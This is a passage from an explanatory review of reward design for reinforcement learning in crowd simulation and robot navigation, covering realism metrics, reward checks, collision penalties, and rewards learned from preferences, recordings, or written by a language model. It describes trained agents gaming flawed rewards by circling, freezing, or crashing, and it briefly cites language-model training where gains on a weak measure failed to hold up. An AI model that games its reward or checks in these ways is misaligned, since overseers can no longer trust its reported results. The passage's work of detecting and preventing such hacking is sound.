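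Trepella and colleagues then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the measures. The best subset, which reached 0.54, combined the robot's average speed, three measures of its distance from people, and an estimate of how strongly it disturbed them. But they chose this subset using the same 24 runs that produced the 0.54, and with so many subsets, some would do well by chance, so it needs to be tested on new runs.

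Smoothness was especially hard to measure. The researchers expected total turning to reflect it, but only travel time correlated reliably with the smoothness ratings. Path length also predicted people's opinions poorly. Total turning and path length should detect circling, so these results are discouraging, although the robot's runs may have contained little of it. Respondents also watched the runs from above, and viewers of simulated crowds agreed with the realism score less often from that view.

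*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) collects ratings of discomfort and workload from people who share a space with a robot. It also measures those people's movements, including unnecessary turning per metre and average acceleration. Measuring neighbours' movements would also work in a crowd simulator, where an agent that behaves oddly may force those around it to swerve or brake. There is still no standard set of measures. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for robots among people, uses ten numerical measures alongside qualitative ones and describes the choice of measures as an open research problem.

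### Training agents on a realism metric

If a metric can measure realism, a designer might use it as a reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) called this a promising direction and pointed to the 21-feature score. Most of its features are averages over agents and time steps, so each agent could receive its own share as a reward at every step.

If the score were used as the training reward, it would stop being good evidence of realism. Among ordinary simulated crowds, those with normal speeds and few collisions tend to look more real, so a high score is informative. But training searches for any behaviour that raises the score, so it will find combinations of feature values that ordinary crowds never produce, including some that look wrong.

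The formula already contains one such loophole. If real walking speeds follow a bell curve, the average cost for speed in a real crowd is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, because most people walk faster or slower than the mean. A crowd in which everyone walks at exactly the mean speed has a cost of zero. Speed has a weight of 0.20, so the uniform crowd scores about 0.06 higher. One of the 21 features rewards variety, but its weight is only 0.02, so it can't cancel the gain. Agents trained on this score would have an incentive to all walk at the mean speed, which would earn them a higher score than real people.

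The agents would also have little reason to arrive, because the weights for reaching the goal and heading towards it add up to less than 0.015. A designer would have to add an arrival reward and choose its weight by hand, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cabrero Daniel and colleagues optimised their score by tuning the parameters of a hand-written simulator, not by training a policy. In a circle scene, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.79. The agents' paths became visibly smooth and free of collisions, but the agents still walked faster and passed closer to each other than real people do. This improvement doesn't show that training a policy on the score would be safe, because a neural network has far more freedom to exploit loopholes than a simulator with few adjustable parameters.

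#### Measures that the policy never trained on

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, proposes a safeguard in which the designer scores the same runs with both the training measure and a panel of measures that the policy never trained on. At regular points during training, the designer takes the runs that the training measure accepted and records what share the panel rejects. If that share grows, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the training measure without getting better at the task.

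The designer can also compare the first and last versions of the policy:

transfer ratio = gain on the panel / gain on the training measure.

A ratio of 1 means the whole improvement also appears on the panel, and 0 means none of it does. A negative ratio means the policy got worse on the panel while its training score rose. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains alongside the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small.

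Crowd measures come in different units, so they first need a common scale. One option is to set the untrained crowd at 0 and a real recording at 1. If training raises the training score to 0.8 and the panel's average to 0.2, the ratio of the panel's average to the training score is 0.25. A ratio that low would be a reason to watch the crowd closely, but it wouldn't prove reward hacking, because the panel might be less sensitive to a genuine improvement.

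The panel is useful only if its measures differ from the training measure. For a crowd trained on the 21-feature score, the density curve would be a poor choice because the score already includes it. Prediction error on unused recordings, success rate and viewers' ratings would be better. The designer also has to avoid repeatedly adjusting the reward until the crowd scores well on the panel, because that would amount to slowly training on the panel.

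Some of the measures Hong and colleagues used to evaluate their method overlap with its training. The training score rewarded progress towards the goal and staying in suitable areas, and it penalised abrupt movement and the risk of collision. Success rate and time spent in unsuitable areas overlap heavily with that score. Distance to recorded paths overlaps with an earlier stage of training, in which the policy imitated recordings. Viewers' ratings and how close agents stayed to the centre of their group had no direct counterpart in training. The new method was best or tied for best at staying close to the group in four of the five scenes, but the ratings are more direct evidence that its movement looks human.

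Wan and colleagues found no robotics study that had measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned score before the score stops reflecting performance on the task. They cite work on language models in which an independent panel did not confirm the gains shown by a weak training measure, and the gap between the two widened as training went on. The same could happen in crowd simulation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

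### One circling agent in a normal crowd

A panel of averages can miss a rare failure, as Energy+ can. *Context-Dependent Crowd Evaluation* points out that a crowd can look right overall while a few individuals behave wrongly, and that finding those individuals by eye is tedious.

If one agent in a crowd of 50 circled for a whole episode while the others walked like real people, the crowd's realism score would fall by less than 0.02, even if that agent's own score fell from 0.92 to zero. That drop is well within the normal variation between real recordings. The density curve and the distribution of speeds would change just as little.

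The remedy is to score each agent separately and look at the worst results. *Context-Dependent Crowd Evaluation* builds a database of behaviour from video of a real crowd, then searches it for examples similar to each simulated agent's behaviour. An agent with no close match is worth inspecting.

The examples have to last long enough to reveal unrealistic movement that looks normal in a single step. An agent that turns 10 degrees in a tenth of a second might be rounding a corner, and a database of single steps would contain many matches. An agent that does this 36 times in a row in the same direction has walked in a complete circle. A designer could therefore add up how far each agent turns over several seconds and list those that turn further than anyone in the recordings.

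Some agents on the list will be behaving sensibly. Close encounters are rare in recordings, so an agent that steps back to let someone through a narrow hallway may have no match either. Someone still has to watch a handful of clips, but not the whole crowd.

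## How can a designer check a reward before trusting it?

A designer can find many faults in a reward with simple arithmetic before training any agent on it. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for the rewards of self-driving cars, and most also work for pedestrians. A reward that fails any of the first four is definitely faulty, and one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

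| Check | What the designer looks for | Example from crowds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that it is harmless | Rewarding progress without penalising retreat |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Two paths that the reward ranks differently from nearly everyone | Looping at a blocked gap scores higher than waiting |
| 3. Too much accepted risk | The chance of a collision at which setting out still beats standing still | A robot that should set out even if it will probably hit someone |
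| 4. Learnable loopholes | Odd behaviour that agents keep learning because it earns more | Pacing to collect progress rewards |
| 5. Missing attributes | Results that matter but have no term | Smooth movement |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Results that two or more terms count | A time penalty on top of an energy penalty |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights tuned until the trained agents looked right | Most published crowd rewards, probably |
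| 8. Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or end condition | An energy reward with no stated time limit |

The shaping theorem deals with the first check, and the repaired-path test is a way of carrying out the fourth.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and examined ten of them especially closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with the return when it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

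This can happen when the progress reward collected before the crash exceeds the collision penalty. The reward that Sathyamoorthy and colleagues used for a robot in dense crowds has the same weakness. It gives 2.5 per metre of progress and subtracts 20 for a collision. A robot that crashes halfway along a 20-metre route has earned 25 and lost 20, so it ends with 5, while a robot that stands still ends with 0. The crash scores higher on any route longer than 16 metres. (This assumes that the collision ends the episode, and it leaves out waypoints and the smaller penalties for turning and closeness.)

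A shaping term that followed the theorem exactly would avoid this, because the robot that crashed and the robot that stood still would get the same total shaping reward.

The 2022 crowd weights fail the check in another way. Under these weights, an agent that pushes against other people for an entire 8-metre walk loses only 3.6 for contact and, if the contact doesn't slow it down, ends with a total reward of about 14. An agent that waits two seconds for a gap and then walks without touching anyone ends with about −6.

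### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check adds probability. Suppose an agent can stand still or set out, and if it sets out, it either arrives or has a collision. Standing still and setting out have equal expected returns when the chance of a collision is

accepted risk = (return for arriving − return for standing still) / (return for arriving − return for colliding).

The designer then compares this figure with the risk that people would accept. None of the nine driving rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, according to Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. Under the strictest of them, driving would still score higher than staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

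The widely copied robot reward gives 1 for arriving, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for standing still. Heading for the goal therefore has a higher expected reward than standing still as long as the risk of collision is below 1/1.25, or 80%. Discounting changes this limit only a little, to 77% if γ is 0.99, the goal is 40 steps away and a collision would come after 20 steps.

#### The road-crossing reward

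*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (September 2026) gives a reward of 40 for crossing the road, up to 5 for progress and −120 for being hit. If no other terms applied and any collision came halfway across, crossing would have a positive expected reward whenever the chance of being hit was below 45/162.5, or about 28%.

But a pedestrian who never crosses loses 0.02 every tenth of a second, which adds up to 12 over the maximum episode length of 60 seconds. Cars passing a pedestrian who waits close to the kerb could also trigger the penalty of 3 for a vehicle within 3 metres. The table uses an invented 12-metre crossing, which takes 10 seconds at the model's walking speed of 1.2 m/s.

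| Terms included | Crossing safely | Hit halfway | Never crossing | Accepted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival, collision, progress | 45 | −117.5 | 0 | 28% |
| The same, plus time | 43 | −118.5 | −12 | 34% |
| The same, plus ten cars passing close to the waiting pedestrian | 43 | −118.5 | −42 | 53% |
| Arrival, collision, progress and time, with γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second | 16.5 | −71.4 | −2.0 | 21% |

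The third row counts one step of closeness for each car and none for the pedestrian who crosses, so a penalty meant to keep pedestrians away from traffic could lead them to walk into it.

The accepted risk does not predict how often vehicles will hit the pedestrian, because a pedestrian who can wait for a better gap has no reason to take the worst acceptable one. In 10,000 test episodes, vehicles hit the trained pedestrian in 7.5%, and the pedestrian failed to cross in 10.2%.

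For that choice, a more useful figure is the highest risk of being hit that a pedestrian maximizing this reward would take to save one second. Without discounting, a second of waiting reduces the total reward by 0.2, and being hit reduces it by 161.5 compared with crossing safely, so the limit is about 0.12%. Waiting also delays the reward for arriving, so discounting raises the limit to between 1% and 2%, a risk no sensible person would take to save one second. The lower figure applies if γ counts once per decision, every 0.3 seconds, and the higher one if it counts every 0.1 seconds.

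#### Collisions of different severity

A high accepted risk of collision is less alarming when a collision means brushing someone's shoulder, as people do all the time in a packed station. But most rewards have a single collision penalty for every kind of contact. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found the same problem in many driving rewards, which penalise a minor bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative it describes is a penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the vehicle's speed at impact. For walkers, this would penalise a collision at 2 m/s nearly eight times as heavily as one at 0.3 m/s. A crowd designer should probably use the relative speed of the two people, since an agent can be standing still when someone runs into it.

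### Missing and redundant terms

A designer can find missing terms by listing the outcomes that matter and looking for each one in the reward formula. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine driving papers whose rewards left out passenger comfort.

A crowd reward from October 2026 has a more serious gap. Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, trained an agent that moves the barriers at a large event such as a pilgrimage. The pedestrians themselves don't learn. At each step, the agent's penalty is

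λ_s × (share of pedestrians who have stopped) + λ_v × (1 − mean speed / maximum speed),

where the weights λ_s and λ_v add up to 1. The formula has no term for arrivals. It also has no term for regulating the flow of people, which is what the barriers are for. In the table, the last column is the reward calculated with equal weights, because the paper doesn't give the actual ones.

| Barriers | Share stopped | Speed, as a share of maximum | Pedestrians per second | Reward |
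| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original layout | 0.104 | 0.887 | 4.6 | −0.109 |
| Learned layout | 0.072 | 0.942 | 5.1 | −0.065 |
| All open | 0.035 | 1.000 | 5.4 | −0.018 |
| All closed | 0.642 | 0.304 | 2.0 | −0.669 |

Opening every barrier gives the best reward whatever the weights, because it has the lowest share of stopped pedestrians and the highest speed. Alolyan and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the purpose. They say the learned layout still regulates the crowd, but they don't measure regulation, and nothing in the reward encourages it. If the learned barriers do hold people back, it must be because training stopped short of the best reward or the agent couldn't move the barriers far enough.

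Arrivals rose in this experiment because pedestrians who walk faster usually arrive sooner. The reward doesn't guarantee more arrivals, and it could even discourage them if the share of stopped pedestrians is measured only among those who haven't left the scene. Suppose 10 of 100 pedestrians are standing still. When 50 of the walkers arrive and leave, the share rises from 10% to 20%, and the reward falls.

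#### Terms that overlap

When two reward terms measure the same result, that result can carry more weight than the designer intended. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) note that an agent trained on energy use is penalized twice for a collision, once through the collision penalty and again through the energy it needs to get moving afterwards. The energy formula also includes 2.23 joules per kilogram for each second, so a reward with a separate time penalty counts time twice.

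*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a more systematic way to choose reward terms. The designer writes down the goals of the task and asks why each one matters, until the answers reach results that matter for their own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds a measurable quantity for each result and draws arrows from causes to effects. A quantity is covered if the reward measures it directly or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm finds the least burdensome set of terms that covers the quantities for all the results.

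This rule reveals the fault in the comfortable-speed term. The energy an agent uses on a walk depends on both its speed and how long it walks. The term covers only speed, so agents can lengthen their paths without a penalty. But the rule works only if the diagram includes every cause, and a designer who forgets that agents can walk in circles will also forget to draw the arrow from walking time to energy.

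*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can lead to severe misalignment. This result helps a designer identify the most dangerous extra terms. Tasks are vulnerable when agents can't visit the truly rewarding situations often but can keep returning to merely promising ones. Walking to a goal is such a task, because an agent arrives only once but can stay near the goal indefinitely. Even a small bonus for being close to the goal is therefore risky.

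### Plotting the return before training

Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) recommend testing the weights in a much simpler model first. Theirs has one agent, which walks d metres in a straight line at a constant speed v. With the weights from the 2022 reward, the return is

R(v) = γᵀc_g + Σ γⁱ(c_p·v·Δt − c_v|v − v*|^c_e − c_t),

where Δt is the length of a time step, T is the number of steps the walk takes, up to the time limit, and the sum runs over those steps. The designer calculates R for a range of speeds and sees which one comes out highest. This takes a few lines of code, while each training run in the study took between one and five hours.

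The table applies the model to an 8-metre walk with γ = 0.99 and steps of a twelfth of a second. The exponent c_e is 1, and only the speed weight c_v changes.

| Speed weight | Standing still | 1 m/s | 1.33 m/s | 2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.4 | 8.7 | 10.3 | **12.4** |
| 0.05 | −6.2 | 7.6 | 10.3 | **11.1** |
| 0.1 | −12.0 | 6.6 | **10.3** | 9.8 |
| 0.75 | −86.8 | −6.7 | **10.3** | −6.9 |

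(As printed, the formula also gives the discounted arrival reward to an agent that never arrives. The table leaves this out.)

The best speed drops from 2 m/s to 1.33 m/s between weights of 0.05 and 0.1, which fits the study's threshold of about 0.09. A rough calculation explains why. Around 1.33 m/s, walking 0.1 m/s faster raises the rest of the return by about 0.4, because every reward comes sooner. The walk takes 72 steps, which count for about 50 after discounting, so with a weight of c_v, the speed term lowers the return by 0.1 × 50 × c_v, or 5c_v. The gain and the loss are equal when c_v is 0.08, close to the study's threshold.

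The same reasoning explains why the study found a best speed of 1.39 m/s instead of 1.33 m/s with an exponent of 2 and a weight of 0.75. A squared penalty is almost flat near the comfortable speed, so the agent gains by going slightly faster. Lowering the discount factor raises the best speed further. With an exponent of 1 and a large enough weight, the best speed stays at 1.33 m/s whatever the discount factor.

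A model of one agent on a clear path can't reveal problems that involve other people, such as the comfortable-speed term's penalty for waiting. A designer can extend the model with little extra work by calculating the return for a few more options, such as stopping for two seconds, looping for two seconds or pushing through a group.

### When a strict collision penalty stops learning

Passing the risk check often requires a much larger collision penalty. In the road-crossing example, the penalty for being hit would have to rise from 120 to about 5,500 to bring the accepted risk down from 34% to 1%. Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to penalties this large. An untrained agent collides often, so it correctly learns that it is not yet good enough to set out, and it never improves because it stays where it is.

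In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained simulated drones to explore a building together. In early versions with collision penalties, the drones stayed still to avoid collisions. The researchers switched to rewarding only newly discovered area. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem with a robot in a maze. Too large a penalty for touching walls kept the robot from learning to go through gaps, and too small a penalty let it slide along the walls. The designers chose a moderate penalty of 0.5 and added a reward of 0.02 for every step of forward movement, which could reward wandering. Twenty-five such steps offset one wall contact, though the reward of 100 for reaching the goal makes wandering a poor strategy in a short episode.

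Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already moves sensibly, or with a small penalty that is raised as the agent improves. The penalty ends at its true value, so the smaller early penalties don't change which policy is best.

The formula for accepted risk shows how fast the penalty can rise. If arriving earns 1, standing still earns 0 and the current policy collides in a share q of its attempts, setting out is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below

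(1 − q)/q.

The penalty can be as high as 1 for an agent that collides half the time. This limit rises to 4 at a collision rate of 20%, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. A designer could measure the collision rate during training and keep the penalty at, say, half the current limit.

In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also treated collisions more strictly as a four-legged robot learned to move through cluttered spaces. Early in training, a collision seldom ended the episode, so the robot could keep exploring. As it got closer to its goals, collisions became more likely to end the episode and bring a penalty. The robot then often restarted from about two seconds before the collision, which gave it repeated practice at the hard part.

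#### Problems with changing the penalty

Changing a penalty during training makes learning harder because the algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and every change puts those estimates out of date. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran into this problem when it gradually raised the collision penalty from zero. Its solution included saving the best collision-free episodes for the agent to imitate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes can also encourage loopholes or leave a policy suited to an intermediate reward rather than the final one. It recommends testing against the final task throughout training and tracking each reward term separately.

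The first increase can also come too early. Freitag and colleagues wait until progress levels off and the agent earns at least 1.5 times as much reward as a random policy. Without the second condition, an agent that hasn't started learning could trigger the increase, because its progress is also flat.

Agents can also learn to push through people while the collision penalty is low, and this habit may be as hard to unlearn as rushing past the moving car. Raising the penalty gradually also won't fix a final value that is too high for the scene. If even the best walkers in a dense crowd touch someone on 5% of their journeys, a final penalty of 99 makes standing still the best policy.

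### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the driving papers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had chosen some terms, trained an agent and adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) set the reward weights for their crowd simulator in much the same way.

Judging a reward by watching trained agents can miss faults, because the designer sees only what one learning algorithm did with the reward in a few scenes and a limited amount of training. A loophole that the agent hasn't found yet stays in the reward, and longer training may uncover it.

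Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how well a reward tuned for one training set-up works in others. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

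Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. Then they changed the discount factor, γ, and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were barely correlated, at between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward produced at least four times as much eating with γ = 0.8 as with γ = 0.99. Many of the 5,196 were poor rewards that no expert would write, which may have lowered the correlations. But the result was similar when they took 107 rewards that experts had written and changed the learning algorithm instead. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

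The yielding robot described earlier is a case closer to crowds, because how often it stopped for people depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

#### What experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for the grid world. In the hardest layout, where food and water are furthest apart, the best policy under 53% of the rewards failed at the task. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems reasonable. The agent earns 0.3 at every step by doing so, and would have to risk getting thirsty to reach the food.

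Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was without adding up the reward an agent would collect by staying in it. A crowd designer makes the same mistake by deciding that walking at 1.33 m/s is good and standing still is bad without working out how much reward an agent earns by walking in circles.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, but their threshold was only 2% of the highest possible score, so the 68% may overstate the problem.

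Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping term that is kept separate from the true reward, since shaping only aids learning. And if watching the agents shows that the designer misunderstood the task, the designer should correct the reward. For a crowd, this means settling the terms for arrivals, contact and effort first, and adjusting only the guiding potential when training fails. Before relying on the result, the designer should retrain with another discount factor or algorithm and in scenes not used for tuning.

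Other people can repeat these checks only if the designer publishes everything that affects the return. Only one of the ten driving papers Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full reward, the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end an episode. The barrier paper leaves out its discount factor and its two weights.

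## Do rewards learned from people avoid the problem?

Agents can also hack a reward learned from people, because it is still a proxy for what the designer wants. Its loopholes come from behaviors that people never compared or situations missing from the recorded data, rather than from badly chosen weights. Most of these methods also keep some terms or criteria that the designer sets by hand.

### Asking people which path is better

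Preference learning replaces the reward formula with a neural network that learns from people's choices. Wang and colleagues, who blamed the widely copied robot reward for abrupt reversals and invasive closeness, trained a robot this way in four steps:

1. The researchers steered the simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard.
2. The robot explored by itself for 3,000 episodes, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already met.
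3. Ten students and professionals in robotics compared pairs of 15-second clips and said which was better, or that they were equally good. They made 1,500 comparisons, mostly of pairs that the reward network was unsure about.
4. The robot trained on the network's reward. Whenever the network changed, the program recalculated the rewards of all stored attempts.

The network gives a reward for every step. If R_A and R_B are the totals for two clips, the method assumes that a rater prefers clip A with probability

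e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

(The printed formula's denominator is e^(R_A + R_B), which must be a slip, because clip A's total would then cancel out.) Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance. A's chance is 73% if its total is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the raters' answers.

The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the clips' totals. Each clip has 35 steps, so adding 0.05 to the reward for every step raises every total by 1.75 and changes none of the predictions. But it can change what the robot does. Suppose the network gives 2 for arriving and nothing for any other step. Without discounting, a robot that arrives after 40 steps earns 2, and one that wanders until a 200-step time limit earns nothing. With the extra 0.05 per step, they earn 4 and 10, so wandering becomes the better choice.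 Subtracting 0.05 instead penalizes every step, so the robot may learn to end the episode early, perhaps by colliding. The raters' answers can't be used to tell which version is right unless some clips differ in length. Wang and colleagues' robot did learn to reach its goals, so the reward level their network learned must have been workable.

The robot also kept much further from people than robots trained on the hand-written reward. A second version, which learned from preferences but without the keyboard demonstrations or the exploration phase, spent 2.9% to 6.1% of the time within 0.3 metres of someone, depending on how many people were present. That was one to two percentage points more than the full version but still far less than any robot with the hand-written reward, so the demonstrations account for little of the difference. The preferences may account for most of it, but the preference-trained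 robots also used a different learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues then had ten people walk near a physical robot in three scenarios. The robot ran either SARL, a controller trained on the hand-written reward, or one of the two preference-trained policies, and participants didn't know which. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated the full preference-trained policy clearly more comfortable and natural. One liked that it "turned right to give me enough space". Everyone else's comfort ratings differed little. The study was small, its participants averaged about 22 years old, and the safeguard against sharp turns probably lowered SARL's ratings.

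#### When people overweight rare collisions

The preference formula also assumes that people judge risks by their average outcome. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested what happens when they don't. In experiments on decisions under risk, people tend to give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. One standard formula for this replaces a probability p with

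w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^δ).

With δ = 0.69, a common estimate for losses, people treat a 1% risk of collision as if it were nearly 6%. A method that assumes people use the true probability can reproduce their caution only by making the collision penalty nearly six times too large. That penalty is then wrong for other risks. For example, people treat a 30% risk as if it were 32%, so the true penalty would be about right in that case.

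Tung and colleagues simulated a robot among pedestrians and used computer-generated raters instead of people. When the raters overweighted rare losses, a method that accounted for this chose better actions than the usual method. When the raters judged risks by their average outcome, the usual method did better. A designer therefore needs to know how raters treat risk before choosing a method. If the learned collision penalty is inflated, it could also bring back the freezing that large hand-set penalties cause.

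### Preferences without people

Human comparisons take time to collect, and raters disagree. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, therefore replace the raters with rules. Their program takes two 15-step clips of a robot among pedestrians and labels them as follows:

- If only one clip contains a collision, the other is better, by 0.9 to 0.1.
- Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal is better, by 0.7 to 0.3. Equal progress gives 0.5 to 0.5.
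- Time spent dangerously close to people shifts the labels in the second rule by up to about 0.08.

The only human judgement left is the designers' choice of criteria, ordering and label values, so this is a hand-made reward in another form. Under the preference formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2 in total reward, and a label of 0.7 to a difference of 0.85. For any single pair, avoiding a collision therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as making more progress, whether the lead in progress is a centimetre or a metre.

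The third rule can never override the second, so a clip in which the robot gets one centimetre further wins even if that robot is dangerously close to someone throughout and the other robot keeps its distance. The labels also do not solve the circling problem, because waiting at a blocked gap and walking a closed loop there produce the same progress. The two clips get equal labels unless one robot comes closer to people.

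Chen and colleagues compared their reward with a hand-designed one and with one learned from human labels, using three algorithms that learn from a fixed set of earlier attempts. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 tests.

| Learning algorithm | Hand-made reward | Learned from human labels | Learned from rule-based labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
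| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The rule-based labels did best with every algorithm, but with IQL their lead was only six tests in 500, which could be chance. The hand-made reward's success rate ranged from 36% to 93% depending on the algorithm, so results from a single algorithm don't show how good a reward is in general.

With TD3BC, the robot trained on the human-labelled reward failed in a familiar way. It collided in only 7.0% of tests, compared with 13.0% under the hand-made reward, but ran out of time in 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe it as overly conservative and blame the raters' subjectivity for the weaker results. But they measured only success, collisions, time-outs and travel time, which are close to the criteria in their own rules. If the raters cared about comfort or natural movement, these tests couldn't have shown it.

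### Rewarding agents for moving like recorded pedestrians

Recordings show how people moved without anyone having to rate them. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Agent Navigation using Knowledge Distillation*, Xu and Karamouzas (2021) first trained a network to predict what a recorded pedestrian would do next. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing velocities close to the network's prediction.

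This human-likeness term is a small part of the reward, with a weight of 0.02 compared with 0.08 for the term that rewards walking towards the goal at 1.3 m/s. There are also hand-set rewards for arriving and penalties for colliding. The velocity term helps keep the learned term reliable, because the network's predictions become unreliable when agents move at speeds unlike those in the recordings.

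The hand-set parts of the reward have to balance here too. With the signs corrected, both terms are positive at every step. An agent standing still misses the target velocity by 1.3 m/s but earns about 0.026 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of about 2.6 if it stands there forever with γ = 0.99. So the arrival reward has to be large enough to make ending the episode worthwhile.

The table shows the share of agents that reached their goals in scenes with 24 agents.

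| Training | Circle | Corridor | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of recordings only | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| A hand-made reward for arriving quickly | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Hand-made terms plus human-likeness | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Imitation alone did badly because the recordings didn't cover the situations the agents got into. The rewards in the last two rows differ in how they treat speed as well as in the human-likeness term, so that term alone doesn't explain the gap between them. In a separate test in the circle, Xu and Karamouzas trained agents with only the human-likeness term, only the velocity term, or both. The human-likeness term alone gave the worst results on success, path length and energy, and the combination gave the best results overall.

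Their most useful result comes from the choreographed circle crossing with six agents, where the hand-made reward produced a vortex in which everyone turned in unison. Agents with the human-likeness term instead changed both speed and direction, and their paths varied more, as real people's paths did in the same scene. This suggests that recordings can supply something the usual terms lack, although it is one example and the researchers didn't measure the variety.

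They also compared the agents' speeds, turning and distances with a recording of students on a campus and found a good match. But the prediction network had learned from the same recording, so this is weaker evidence than a match with new recordings would be.

### Rewarding familiar situations

*GREIL-Crowds* (Charalambous, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) rewards agents for being in situations that are common in a recorded crowd, on the assumption that people stay where they feel comfortable. It describes each situation with 36 numbers: the agent's speed, the difference between its actual and desired velocities, and the distance and relative velocity of the nearest neighbour in each of 11 directions.

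For every recorded situation, the program finds the distance to the 100th most similar recorded situation. This distance is small for common situations and large for rare ones. A new situation then earns a reward equal to the share of recorded situations that are rarer. The most typical situation earns 1, and one unlike anything in the recording earns 0. (Taken together, the printed formulas would reward rarity instead, but the text makes the intention clear.)

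The reward has no separate term for reaching the goal. Agents trained on a recording of 24 people walking in roughly the same direction first learned to bunch together and ignored their goals. Later in training they learned to walk to their goals as a group, so the bunching was not a lasting hack.

A more lasting loophole is that the reward favours agents that behave more typically than real people. Recorded situations earn 0.5 on average. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 5 over an endless episode, while an agent always in the most typical situation would earn 10. Charalambous and colleagues wanted rare situations to occur about as often as in real life, but maximising this reward pushes agents towards common ones. Their trained crowds still included agents that wandered or stopped suddenly, so training had evidently not pushed every agent into the most typical behaviour.

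The method also depends heavily on the recording. A reward learned from 148 recorded pedestrians produced groups, lone walkers and sudden stops in new scenes. But a reward learned from eight people who stood and chatted failed when the researchers put 40 agents in a larger area. The agents ran about without ever stopping next to each other.

Charalambous and colleagues compared their method with a hand-made reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for colliding and 2.5 per metre of progress. The paths looked similar, but agents with the hand-made reward walked as fast as they could and formed no groups. The reward had no speed term, so a designer could have predicted and prevented the hurrying. The missing groups are better evidence for learning from recordings, because a formula for when people join or leave a group would be hard to write.

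The later *CEDRL* (Panayiotou, Aristidou and Charalambous, 2025) adds an adjustable weight for complexity. Raising it makes agents wander, stand together, and join and leave groups more often. Users of this data-driven method therefore still have to set a weight.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, keep the reward as readable code but have a language model write and revise it. Each search works on eight candidate rewards in three stages:

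1. The candidates score stored robot paths from 100 scenes. The program checks how closely each candidate's ranking of the paths matches a fixed rule that puts success above progress and progress above collision. The language model revises the candidates over ten rounds.
2. The program trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the code in light of the results. This happens 16 times.
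3. The program trains full policies for 10 million steps each, in three rounds.

In the last two stages, the language model receives the success rate, travel time, path length, time spent intruding on people's predicted positions, and average closest distance to a person. It then ranks the candidates. The paper gives no formula for weighing these measures against each other, so the trade-off that a designer would have set with weights depends on the language model's judgement.

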